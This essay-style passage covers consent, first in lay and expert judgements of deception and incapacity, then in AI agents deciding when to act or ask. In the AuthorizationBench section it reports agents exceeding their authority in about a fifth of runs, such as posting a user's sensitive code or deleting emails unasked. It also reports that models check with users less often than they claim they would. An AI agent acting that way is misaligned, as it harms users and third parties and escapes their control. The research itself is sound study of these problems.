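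But a rating of 42 is below the midpoint. When asked to vote as jurors, 60 per cent of those who read about the lie said the surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69 per cent of those who read about the refusal. Chance could explain this difference. These answers are much closer to the law than the answers about Frank. They suggest that Sommers's general conclusion, that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud, depends a good deal on which story people read.

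The contrast between lies and threats is clearer. In Sommers's scenario, Kevin wants to sleep with Ann, who will not sleep with married men. In one version he lies about being married, and in another he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. A separate group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong, yet the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Sommers then added a version in which Kevin buys Ann drinks until she can hardly stand. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the sex was consensual averaged 5.5 for the lie, 3.9 for the drinks and 3.2 for the threat.

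Participants often explained that Ann could have turned Kevin down when he lied but had no real choice when he threatened her. Their explanation resembles Mandava and Millum's test for coercion, which is whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. A lie leaves Ann's alternatives open but hides from her a reason to choose one of them. People who consider only her alternatives will therefore overlook the kind of control that Bromwich and Millum object to.

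### Lies about what a thing is

People do think some lies defeat consent. In another of Sommers's stories, Alexandra wakes up next to her boyfriend's identical twin, who pretends to be her boyfriend, and she says yes when he asks for sex. The average consent rating was 26, compared with 79 when a man lied to her about being married. Alexandra was willing at the time in both stories, so participants can't have judged consent only by how willing she felt.

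The twin's lie may be worse because it matters more to Alexandra, or because it changes what she is agreeing to. To separate these explanations, Sommers ran a study with 604 people. In one story, Steve is about to order a $50 toy, which he will give to charity. What he cares about is earning enough reward points for a free trip to Europe. The clerk tells one of two lies:

- **An essential lie** is about what the thing is. The clerk says that Steve is ordering a bicycle, but the contract is for a camera.
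- **A material lie** is about something that matters to the buyer's decision. The clerk says that the purchase will earn points, but it won't.

In a second story, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to help them learn. The professor either examines his ears after promising to examine his abdomen (an essential lie), or lies about whether the students will learn anything new (a material lie). A third story is about a tattoo. Participants recognised that the material lies mattered more to the victims, but still saw more consent after them than after the essential lies.

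This pattern roughly follows the legal distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement. Bromwich and Millum's account can explain half of it. Steve agreed to buy a bicycle, so a camera is outside the scope of his consent. But on their account the lie about points also defeats his consent, because the clerk used it to control his decision. Sommers objects that the lay view applies one fixed list of important features to everyone. That view protects Steve's choice of toy, which he hardly cares about, better than his choice to earn points, even though consent is supposed to let people act on their own priorities.

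The explanation also risks being circular, because calling a feature essential explains nothing if the only evidence that it is essential is that lies about it defeat consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looked for a separate measure of essence in research on how people describe actions. She considered two linguistic tests. As their names suggest, the "by" test concerns statements that someone did one thing by doing another, and the "basically doing" test concerns what someone was basically doing. Only the "by" test predicted people's judgements of consent.

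People's judgements about consent seem connected to how they mentally divide up actions. However, the second test failed, which is a reason to be cautious about turning "essence" into a rule. An AI system that ignored every lie except those about what a person was basically doing would probably not reproduce people's judgements, let alone improve on them.

### Capacity without reflection

Sommers and Joanna Demaree-Cotton later tested whether people care how someone reaches a decision. Their first study used nine stories, with three versions each of a request for surgery, for sex and for police entry to a home. The person who agrees thinks carefully in one version, could think carefully but doesn't in another, and is unable to in the third. Excluding those who failed attention checks, 364 participants rated the consent on a seven-point scale.

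Ratings of consent averaged 5.98 for the careful person, 6.38 for the thoughtless one and 4.78 for the one who lacked capacity. Participants were less likely to think that the thoughtless person had made the right choice, but they did not rate that person's consent lower. DeGrazia and Millum's view that competent adults may decide foolishly therefore seems close to common sense. But the average rating for the person who lacked capacity was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants thought that incapacity weakened consent but did not clearly invalidate it.

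A second study described the failures more concretely. Marvin agrees to ankle surgery on impulse, because of peer pressure, out of superstition or without informing himself, and the story states that surgery is the wrong choice for him. Ratings of his consent still averaged 5.93, compared with 6.15 when he decided well, a difference that chance could explain.

In the third study, however, thoughtlessness did lower the ratings of consent. Jessica, who is in hospital, lets Sam sell a diamond bracelet that is precious to her, and a stranger called Melanie buys it in good faith. Participants' ratings of Jessica's consent averaged 5.84 when she had thought about the sale, 4.80 when she could have but hadn't, and 2.75 when strong medication left her unable to. The share who thought the bracelet now belonged to Melanie fell in the same order, from 81 to 57 to 21 per cent. Thoughtlessness may have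 lowered the ratings partly because participants also took the thoughtless Jessica to be less capable. The figures are less certain than those of the first study, since Demaree-Cotton and Sommers had to exclude about half of the 303 people they recruited.

A legal commentary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, suggests that these findings help explain why courts enforce contracts that nobody reads. The customer could have read the terms, and that seems to be enough. The commentary adds that the experiments did not test such contracts and that psychological findings do not settle what the law should be. It also notes that most Western legal systems enforce standard contracts in general but strike out unfair terms. This protects customers without requiring courts to treat them as having read the terms.

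### Eight language models and Steve's toy

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, put Steve's story to eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model sees both versions of a story, it may guess what difference the researcher expects and supply it. Arbel avoided this by starting a new session for each answer, with no memory of the others, and randomly assigning one of the two lies. He also told the models to play 202 fictional people with specified ages, incomes, politics and personalities. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, with Sommers's participants for comparison:

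| Rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent after the lie about the toy | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Importance to Steve of the lie about the toy | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance to Steve of the lie about points | 6.31 | 6.41 |

Like people, the models rated the lie about points as more important to Steve but found more consent after it. Seven of the eight models showed each half of this odd pattern. Arbel argues that a model reciting legal doctrine would have found less consent after the more important lie, because what matters in law is whether a lie affects a buyer's decision. He concludes that the models have learned how ordinary people reason.

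Changing the lie moved people's consent ratings by about one point and the models' by about a third of a point. The models also gave much lower ratings overall. People leaned slightly towards saying that Steve had consented after the lie about points, whereas the models' ratings were far below the midpoint after either lie. In the case of the lie about points, a typical model forced to answer yes or no would have disagreed with a typical participant.

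Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models reluctant to say that someone consented, but calls this speculative. Comparing models before and after such training would test this idea. Alternatively, the models may have absorbed the experts' view as well as the public's. Their low ratings fit the philosophers' conclusion that both lies defeat consent, while the small difference between the ratings is in the same direction as in lay opinion. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models share the ordinary concept of consent.

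Sommers published Steve's story and the results in 2020, so the models' training data may have included both, which could also explain part of the match. Using separate sessions stops a model from comparing its answers but not from reproducing a published finding, and Arbel accepts that he cannot rule out such leakage. Agreement among seven models is also weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent witnesses, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

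A further test used a case from earlier research to compare the models' judgements with those of laypeople and people with legal training. A seller tells a customer that there is no fee, but the small print allows a charge of $2.99 each time the customer's payment goes through. In the earlier research, both groups thought it more likely that a court would enforce the fee than that the customer had consented to it, and both rated its fairness lowest. All eight models gave the same order. Across the three questions, five models were closer to the laypeople and three to the legally trained group, a split that could easily be due to chance. On consent, the models' average was about halfway between the two groups.

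### The limits of simulated people

Arbel's method is cheap, and he proposes it as a way for judges and regulators to check their assumptions about what ordinary people think. But collecting more answers from the same eight models is not equivalent to surveying more people. It averages out random variation in each model's answers but does not remove the model's biases. The fictional identities reduced clustering at the top of the importance scale, from 73 to 42 per cent of the models' ratings of the lie about points, but did not bring the consent ratings up to human levels.

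Arbel concludes that such simulations are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. He also warns that they are biased towards majority opinion, become less accurate for narrowly defined groups, and reflect attitudes from when the training text was written. Ahn and colleagues similarly found that models capture average answers much better than individual differences. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact ratings may be out of date.

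The evidence is also limited to one country, because Sommers recruited adults in the United States and Arbel compared the models' answers with theirs. A model could match Americans closely and still misjudge consent in a place where, for example, patients usually expect their families to take part in medical decisions. People elsewhere may also have different expectations of shops and contracts, so translating Steve's story would be a poor test. Researchers could instead ask people in several countries to write and judge their own stories, then check whether a model's answers vary between countries as people's do or stay much the same in every language.

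### Choosing between philosophers, courts and the public

Suppose Mrs Jones, who bought the house with termites, asks an AI system whether she is stuck with it because she signed the contract. If the system applied the public's standard, it might tell her that she consented. That would be bad advice, because the seller's lie would normally allow her to cancel. Sommers worries that people who agree because of a lie may not assert their rights, because they wrongly believe they gave them up. An AI system that repeated the popular view to millions of users would make this problem worse.

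There is still a case for giving the public's view some weight. The legal scholars Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld, whom Sommers discusses, argue that criminal law should reflect the community's sense of justice, partly because people are less willing to obey laws they find unfair. A similar argument applies to AI, because a few companies' systems now answer moral questions for a large part of the public. It would be troubling if those companies quietly replaced common ideas about consent with a philosopher's theory.

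Sommers replies that popular intuitions can be cruel or short-sighted and need justification like any others. Depending on the story, between an eighth and a half of her participants rejected the majority's view, so a summary of "what people think" may leave out a large minority. The lay standard also does badly at letting people decide by their own priorities, which is the main purpose of consent.

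The best standard depends on what the AI system has to do. Arbel distinguishes legal tests based on what ordinary people believe from those based on what people ought to do. If a regulator wants to know whether shoppers will understand a label, the system should predict what they will actually understand, including their mistakes. When Mrs Jones asks about her rights, the system should tell her the law where she lives. If Ellen asks whether she really consented to sex with Frank, there is no single answer. The system could tell her that Frank wronged her, which even those who think she consented accept. It could add that most American states would probably not treat his lie as rape, and that philosophers disagree about how serious the wrong is.

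An AI system that is about to rely on someone's "yes" should use a stricter standard than the public's. It can usually avoid lying, disclose what it knows to be important and correct an obvious mistake with little effort. Applying a strict standard after the act can do more harm, because it may mean undoing a sale that an innocent buyer relied on or convicting someone of a crime. Courts therefore have good reason to be more lenient in some cases, but this doesn't excuse someone who seeks consent with a lie that the public would tolerate. A stricter standard need not go as far as Dougherty's, which would make every undiscovered deal-breaker a problem.

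### The human concept or the right verdicts

Arbel compares a model that has memorised legal rules to a student who has learned the answer key to an exam but not the formulas. Some would say an AI system needs to understand consent as people do. Others would be satisfied if it gave the right answers and asked when it was unsure.

One reason to want a system to have the concept of consent is that nobody can list the right answer for every case. Software that accepts terms for its user raises questions that few people had considered when they formed their views about consent. Judgements about consent also affect other judgements. When participants thought Jessica's consent was weaker, they were less inclined to think that Melanie owned the bracelet, though Melanie had done nothing wrong. They also distinguished consent from good conduct. Most thought it wrong of Sam to sell the bracelet when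 Jessica had agreed without thinking, but on average they still leaned towards saying that she had consented. A system that had learned only which agreements count as valid might get these connections wrong.

On the other side, a system that reliably reached sound conclusions and checked the doubtful ones would protect people however it worked internally. Nurses hand out consent forms without anyone first examining their concept of consent. People who presumably share the concept still split evenly over the HIV story, and philosophers have not settled whether consent is a state of mind or a communication. If agreement obtained through serious lies still counts as consent under the ordinary concept, a system that copied the concept would also copy that fault.

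This second position is attractive, but it relies heavily on asking, which does not always help. If Kevin has lied about his marriage and someone asks Ann whether she consents, she will say yes again. If he has threatened her, she may say yes because she is afraid of him. The useful question in the first case is whether Kevin is married, and in the second whether Ann is free to refuse. To find the right question, a system has to recognize what might be wrong with the "yes". It must also recognize when a case is unclear. After the lie about points, the average human rating was close to the midpoint, but the eight models' ratings were far from it. A model that asked for help only when its own rating was near the midpoint would not have asked in that case.

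So an AI system probably needs much of the concept of consent, including the differences between a lie, a threat, an incapacity and a misunderstanding about scope, but it does not need to share people's tolerance of lies about deal-breakers.

Researchers could help settle how much is necessary by writing new stories in pairs that share almost all their wording but differ in one important fact. In one version of Steve's story, for instance, the charity might accept only bicycles, so that he cares a lot which toy he buys. Other pairs could describe the same facts in very different words. If a system had learned only to match verdicts, its answers would tend to change with the wording rather than the facts.

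Researchers could also ask separately about consent, ownership, punishment and what a third party should do, then check whether changing the facts changes the answers it should and no others. They could let the model ask one question before it decides, and score the question on whether the reply could change the verdict. Looking inside a model might show whether it has a concept of consent at all. If altering the part of its processing that affects judgements about surgery also changed its judgements about police searches and sales, the model would seem to have one concept of consent rather than a collection of separate patterns.

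If a system trained only on verdicts did well on the new stories and asked useful questions, there would be little practical reason to demand more of it. If it did well on familiar stories but was confidently wrong when one important fact changed, more verdicts of the same kind would probably not make it reliable.

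## The consent judgments an AI must make for itself

A developer who doubts a model's judgement about consent can give it rules instead, and models follow clear rules well. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three language models written policies on when to act and when to ask the user first, and they chose correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. But the policies settled every case in that test. An agent that shops, sends emails and manages files will meet cases that the writers of its rules did not anticipate.

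### Why no list of rules is complete

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought the general words in a rule have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

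Waismann had used the term for ordinary descriptive words. He argued, according to Margalit's summary in *Open Texture*, that no set of rules can fix how to use such a word in every situation, because nobody can imagine every situation in advance. A definition of gold might distinguish it from every known metal and still not settle whether a metal that passes the usual tests but gives off a new kind of radiation is gold. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart meant something different, closer to the ordinary vagueness of laws.

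Some doubts about what a person has consented to are familiar, such as whether permission to keep a house tidy covers throwing away old food. Others arise from developments the person could not have foreseen, as when the terms of a social-media account opened in 2009 turn out to matter to realistic fake photographs of its owner.

Suppose a developer tells an agent never to share anyone's personal data without their consent. Sending a patient's medical record to an advertiser clearly breaks the rule. It is less clear whether Ana's agent breaks it by telling a hotel that her brother is vegetarian, or by giving an airline his name to buy him a ticket as a present. The developer could define "share" and "personal data", but the words in those definitions would have doubtful cases of their own. *Metis AI* (2026), which applies Hart's idea to tasks people give AI, adds that people will always dispute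 the correct use of some words, such as "fairness". "Valid", as philosophers apply it to consent, may be another such word.

Careful drafting solves only part of the problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people can write vague or inconsistent rules, and that a model can interpret even a well-written rule differently in different contexts. Pochampally found similar instability when models had no written policy. Presenting the same decisions in a different format changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

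### Six questions in order

When its rules do not settle a case, an agent can still work through a fixed series of questions:

1. Does this act need anyone's consent?
2. If so, whose?
3. Does what that person said or did cover the act?
4. Was their consent valid, even allowing for the AI's own influence on them?
5. Does it still hold?
6. If the answer to question 3, 4 or 5 is "no" or "unclear", may the AI presume consent, must it ask, or must it refrain?

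Answering the questions still takes judgement, since "cover" and "valid" have open texture too. But asking them in this order prevents some common mistakes. For example, an agent that starts by asking whether Ana's instruction covers her brother's passport number has overlooked that the number is not hers.

In Singh's account of consent, an agent's autonomy is responsible if, while running, the agent respects other people's values as well as promoting its user's. An agent that posts Alice's pictures may owe her a formal duty of loyalty, and it owes her friends at least an informal duty not to exploit them. Singh writes that, ideally, anyone an act might affect badly should consent to it.

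This is too broad an answer to the first question. If Ana's agent buys the last two cheap seats to Lisbon, the next customer is worse off, but he had no claim to them. A person can also be wronged without being harmed, as when someone secretly reads a friend's diary and nothing comes of it. The agent should therefore ask whether the act would infringe anyone's claim.

Singh lists nine criteria for the fourth question. The consent must be observable and free. The person giving it must be mentally fit, intend to consent, pay attention, have true and complete beliefs, and meet legal requirements such as a minimum age. The person receiving it must not dominate or mislead the person giving it. Some of these criteria are stricter than the earlier conclusions. Nobody has complete beliefs about an experimental drug, and a competent patient who agrees to surgery without much thought can still consent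 validly.

An agent also cannot observe most of these conditions. Singh accepts that checking some of them would take a long conversation with the user. The agent knows much more about its own conduct, so it should check that first. Before relying on a "yes", it can check whether it left out an alternative, hid a drawback, invented a deadline or repeated a request after a refusal. If it did any of these, it should correct the problem and ask again.

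Singh observes that most writing about consent is about deciding afterwards whether someone committed a wrong, as a court does. An agent has to decide before it acts, when it can often remove any doubt about consent by asking.

### When an AI may presume consent

Implied consent is real consent that someone gives without stating it. If Ana tells an agent to book a trip, she also permits it to pay for the trip, since she could hardly have wanted the booking without the payment. Presumed consent is a prediction that someone would agree if asked. As the discussion of incapacitated patients showed, a person doesn't waive a claim just because someone predicts they would, so anyone who acts on presumed consent needs another justification.

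Emergencies can provide one. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger who would otherwise die, and a neighbour may break a window to put out a fire. An agent could reasonably use the same justification if four conditions hold:

- It cannot reach the person before the chance to act has gone.
- Waiting would cost them something that they clearly care about.
- Nothing suggests that they would refuse.
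- The act goes no further than necessary and is as easy as possible to undo.

Suppose an airline cancels Ana's connecting flight while she is in the air, and the hotels near the airport are filling up. Her agent may reserve a room with free cancellation, and should tell her as soon as she lands. It must not assume that her brother would be happy to share his passport number just because they get on well, since it can message him and ask.

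The agent must refrain when the person has refused, or when it could get a "yes" only through pressure or deception. It must also refrain when it cannot ask and the four conditions do not hold, and the risk of losing a bargain is rarely an emergency that would justify acting without asking.

### The Lisbon booking

Ana asked her agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for herself and her brother for under 600 euros. Comparing fares needs nobody's consent. The first three questions divide the rest of the booking like this:

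| Part of the booking | Whose consent | Did Ana's instruction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two seats and a room for under 600 euros | Ana's | Yes |
| The ordinary terms of a booking | Ana's | Yes, by implication |
| An unusual term, such as selling her data | Ana's | No |
| The pre-ticked insurance | Ana's | No |
| A fare with no refund | Ana's | Unclear |
| The brother's passport details | His | No, and it could not |

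The fourth question is whether the consent Ana did give is valid. She is competent, nobody pressured her and she knew what she was asking for. The agent might still have influenced her, for instance by suggesting Lisbon because a hotel there pays the agent's provider a commission. If so, the agent should tell her before spending her money.

The fifth question is easy to answer if the agent books within minutes. If it has been watching prices for two weeks, it should check before booking whether Ana has since written that she is ill or has to work that weekend.

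Most of the remaining decisions are simple. The agent should untick the insurance box without asking Ana, because this only avoids spending her money. It can accept the ordinary terms, but should decline the unusual one or ask her about it.

The agent should ask her about the missing refund. Suppose the trip costs 480 euros with no refund and 570 with one. Both prices are within her limit, and her instruction does not show which she prefers. The agent should give her both prices and say what she would lose by cancelling. "Confirm now to secure your trip" would be a poor way to ask, because it leaves out the alternative and suggests that she needs to hurry.

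The agent has to ask the brother directly for his passport details, and he could type them into the company's form so that the agent never sees them. The exception is if he gave Ana his passport number so that she could book this trip, because he has then already agreed to her passing it to the airline. If Ana says he did this, her word is evidence of his consent, and the agent can usually rely on it unless something suggests that she is mistaken.

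While it waits, the agent can reserve the trip if the site doesn't require payment. If the brother declines, the agent should not buy Ana a single seat, because she asked for a weekend with him. If Ana does not reply before the cheap fare expires, the agent should not buy the tickets. If she is planning a surprise, she can give the airline her brother's name, as people do when they buy someone a ticket. He can supply his passport number at check-in if the airline allows it.

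### How sure an agent must be

An agent can seldom be certain that an act is within its authority. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of acts that an agent may perform without asking. An act is inside the envelope if it fits what the user asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. The agent must ask if an act is at the boundary of the envelope, and must refer the decision to someone with authority or do nothing if the act is outside it.

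Since the agent may be unsure about these conditions, Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. An act *a* is inside the envelope if

Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) measures how severe the act is, and α is the confidence the act requires. As severity rises, α never falls. In their example, an employee's agent rebooks a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may change a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must get approval to change an international one. They add that a series of steps can be forbidden even if each step is allowed. For example, a company may let someone draft a payment or approve it, but not both.

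Armesto and Kolb do not say how quickly the threshold should rise. A simple version follows from comparing costs. Let *p* be the chance that the user has authorised the act, *L* the loss if she has not, and *c* the cost of asking her. Asking costs *c* and, if she answers correctly, prevents the loss. Acting without asking costs nothing if she authorised the act and *L* if she did not, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. The agent should act without asking only if

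(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*

which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose that interrupting Ana is as bad for her as losing one euro. If an unwanted seat reservation would cost her 20 euros, the agent must be more than 95 per cent sure that she authorised it before acting without asking. If an unwanted phone contract would cost her 1,000 euros, it must be more than 99.9 per cent sure. An agent that is 97 per cent sure in both cases would reserve the seat, because the expected loss is 60 cents, but would ask about the contract, because the expected loss is 30 euros.

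The formula is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of *p*. It would take hundreds of similar cases to find out whether a model whose stated confidence is 99.9 per cent is right only 99 per cent of the time. The agent should therefore ask before serious acts unless the user's permission is explicit.

The agent can also look for the answer before interrupting anyone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) treats an action as licensed if each assumption behind it is checked by the agent, decided by the user, or disclosed by the agent while the user can still object and undo the act. If Ana tells the agent to cancel her restaurant reservation and a full search finds only one, the agent can cancel it. If the search finds two, the agent can ask which she means. The paper cites an older American rule that a human representative who should realise that an instruction has conflicting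 interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

The third condition would let the agent cancel one of the reservations and then tell Ana about the other. That is sensible if she can easily restore the cancelled one. The condition would not justify sending her brother's passport number and telling him afterwards, because he could not undo the disclosure.

### Unauthorised acts that do no harm

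A more basic problem with the formula is that if an unauthorised act would do no damage, *L* is zero and the agent never has to ask. But a neighbour who borrows a car at night without permission wrongs its owner, even if he returns it clean and with a full tank. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some itself. She loses nothing important, but she had kept that decision for herself.

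One reply is to count the wrong as part of the loss. If the agent values Emily's control over her inbox at 50 euros, it must be more than 98 per cent sure before it deletes anything without asking. But this puts a price on her right to decide, so a large enough saving elsewhere could outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs the drawbacks of interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy, but rejects this treatment of authorisation. An agent unsure whether it has authority may ask for it, but may not act, however useful the act would be.

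Taken literally, that rule would stop an agent from doing almost anything, since it is never completely certain. But without some such limit, the formula gives absurd results. Suppose Ana has told her agent not to open her bank statements, so *p* is zero. If reading them would do 50 cents' worth of harm and asking her would cost her one euro, the formula favours reading them without asking.

The formula also leaves out who bears each loss. Asking the brother about his passport takes a little of his time and delays Ana's booking. If the agent sends his details without permission, the whole loss falls on him, so Ana's convenience is not a reason to take that risk.

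So an agent should use the formula only to help decide how sure to be about the scope of a permission that someone has actually given, and only when that person would bear both the burden of being asked and the loss from a mistake. The formula cannot justify ignoring a refusal or substitute for permission that nobody has given.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues used the AuthorizationBench benchmark to test whether agents stay within their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks covering areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right solution but also posts the user's sensitive code in a reply.

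The agent could complete each task within its authority, but no technical barrier stopped it from exceeding that authority. The researchers ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of software for connecting a model to tools, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across combinations of model, effort and software.

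| Comparison | Runs beyond authorisation |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Overstep with or without direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Chance could explain the first two differences. The third is more surprising, because developers worry a lot about planted instructions. Agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures than under planted instructions. These pressures included a vague request or an urgent-looking item next to the one the user had mentioned. Guarding against attackers is therefore not enough to keep an agent within its authority.

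The researchers built the tasks from known failures and added pressure to overstep, so the overall rate does not mean that one in five ordinary errands goes wrong. But they counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others. A single run can also be misleading. When they repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each combination, agents overstepped at least once in 24.3 per cent of the sets of three.

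In some of the disputed cases, it is unclear exactly what the user permitted. In one task, a performer asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of her shows, and the AI agent also sends the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this went too far, but the AI system that judged the runs did not.

The last row of the table shows that agents that asked overstepped less often. This held for every model and persisted after statistical adjustment for the type of task, the model and the software. But it doesn't establish that asking prevents oversteps, because the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask. Those that asked may have been more cautious anyway, or may have had tasks where the boundary was easier to see. Also, in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, the first question came after the first overstep, too late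 to prevent it.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful because it had fixed preferences and refused any specified overstep the agent proposed. Zhang and colleagues warn that real people may be inconsistent, unavailable or tired of confirming things, so researchers would need to study real users before concluding that asking is the cause. A better experiment would require randomly selected agents to ask before particular acts.

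Models may also ask users before acting less often than their stated judgements suggest. Pochampally gave ten models 48 scenarios in two forms. In the first, the model saw a proposed action and said whether to go ahead or ask. In the second, it carried out the task itself and could ask the user at any point. Every model asked less often in the second form, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But a developer who only asks a model what it would do could badly overestimate how often it will check with users.

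### What users regret

People can dislike what an agent did on their behalf even when it did the job well, because it went beyond what they would have authorised. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*, a study in which 20 computer-science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer, for five everyday tasks.

One task was to write and send an email to a professor, and OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' wish to approve this action averaged 4.65, while no other task averaged above 2.85. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk. The stakes were higher when the agent checked which file to submit for a grade, but the wish for approval averaged only 2.40 because students could verify the answer before using it.

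Pochampally and colleagues suspect that people want control over acts that cannot be undone and that others will see. Their study cannot separate the effects of these two features, and its 20 students are a small and unusual group. The models in *DelegationBench* became less willing to act when an action was irreversible, but their willingness hardly changed when other people would see the result.

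In the email task, the user had told the agent to send the message, so it had permission in the ordinary sense. One student acknowledged this but still wanted a chance to review the text. He had authorised the agent to send an email, much as Nora let Felix choose an oven, and then found that he cared about the exact wording. His regret does not make the permission invalid, but it does show that a general instruction is weak evidence that the user would accept every way of carrying it out, and checking with a preview takes only seconds.

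### Approving by habit

If agents ask for permission too often, people may stop reading the requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes this consent fatigue, in which users press "Allow" automatically or choose "Always Allow" to stop the interruptions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that time and fatigue affected how closely they watched their agents.

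Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval requests on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only about actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. A third first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never".

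The first group approved 40.3 per cent of the requests that went beyond the task, the second 46.1 per cent and the third 66.8 per cent. Writing rules offered little protection because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. The comparison between groups is rough because the third group saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them, and Yan assigned some later recruits to that group without randomisation.

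These results are only partly evidence of habit. The first group spent about eight seconds on each decision, which suggests haste. But it also answered the most requests and approved the smallest share of the oversteps, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. Perhaps people who had written rules felt already protected. Others may have wanted the lounge pass, particularly since the money was not real. Once someone knowingly approves an extra purchase, it is authorised, even if she never asked for it.

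An automatic "yes" to a clear request can still be valid, for the same reason that Marvin's thoughtless agreement to surgery can be. The argument is weaker when a developer knows that its agent sends more requests than people can read, because the developer is then relying on inattention that it created.

### Better requests for approval

Users often have only poor safeguards to choose from. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. It reports that the main alternative to constant requests for permission is an AI safeguard that users cannot always control.

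Li and colleagues propose a system, ConLeash, that asks users for permissions with a stated scope, such as sending files from one folder to one recipient, rather than a general permission to "send email". Later actions within that scope go ahead without another question, and any action outside it triggers a new one. On recorded sequences of agent actions, the system let through 98.3 per cent of harmless steps and caught 99.4 per cent of steps that exceeded the permission. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to ordinary permission buttons.

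Other proposals concern how an AI should word a request for confirmation and what the answer authorizes. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a request should name the exact action and its important details instead of asking "Are you sure?" *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) limits each confirmation to a single action, provided that action does not change, and separates questions of fact from requests for permission. If a customer-service agent asks Ana why she wants to cancel an order, her explanation does not give it permission to cancel.

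Pochampally's experiments show why it matters that an agent asks for permission separately from other questions. After a simple request for permission, a plain "yes" led the agent to act 97.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 75 per cent when the agent had combined the request with one for information, and to 33 per cent when it had asked about timing. If Ana replies "yes" to "Shall I book the 480-euro trip, or would you like a refundable one?", it is unclear which option she wants.

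Scoped permissions reduce the number of requests, while single-use confirmations increase it, so an agent should use them for different acts. A standing permission suits acts that affect only the user and she can easily reverse, such as sorting files. A fresh confirmation suits payments, messages to other people and permanent deletion. Pochampally and colleagues would add a preview before such acts and a log of minor ones. Eight of their students were surprised that the agent had saved a new file, and a brief note would have been enough to tell them.

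### What developers ask of their models

Developers' policies combine rules with judgement. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases but mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. This approach suits consent, because rules can't settle every case in advance. This section compares the constitution with the September 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec.

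The constitution and the Model Spec take different approaches to asking for approval. The constitution treats waiting for an answer as a drawback and encourages Claude to keep working in the meantime or make choices that people can reverse. It recommends pausing above all before a potentially destructive act, which is close to a threshold that rises with severity. The Model Spec puts more weight on agreement beforehand. Before a model works independently for long, it should have a clear scope that settles which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. An agent needs both, because agreement beforehand makes the user's consent easier to prove and judgement at the time works better in cases that nobody foresaw.

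The constitution's rules on manipulation forbid exploiting people's psychological weaknesses and allow appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles Kiener's requirement that a doctor be able to justify a nudge to her patient. The Model Spec forbids a model from steering users towards its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts. The constitution's test is more useful when the agenda belongs to the user, as when Ana's agent tries to get her brother's passport number only because she wants it.

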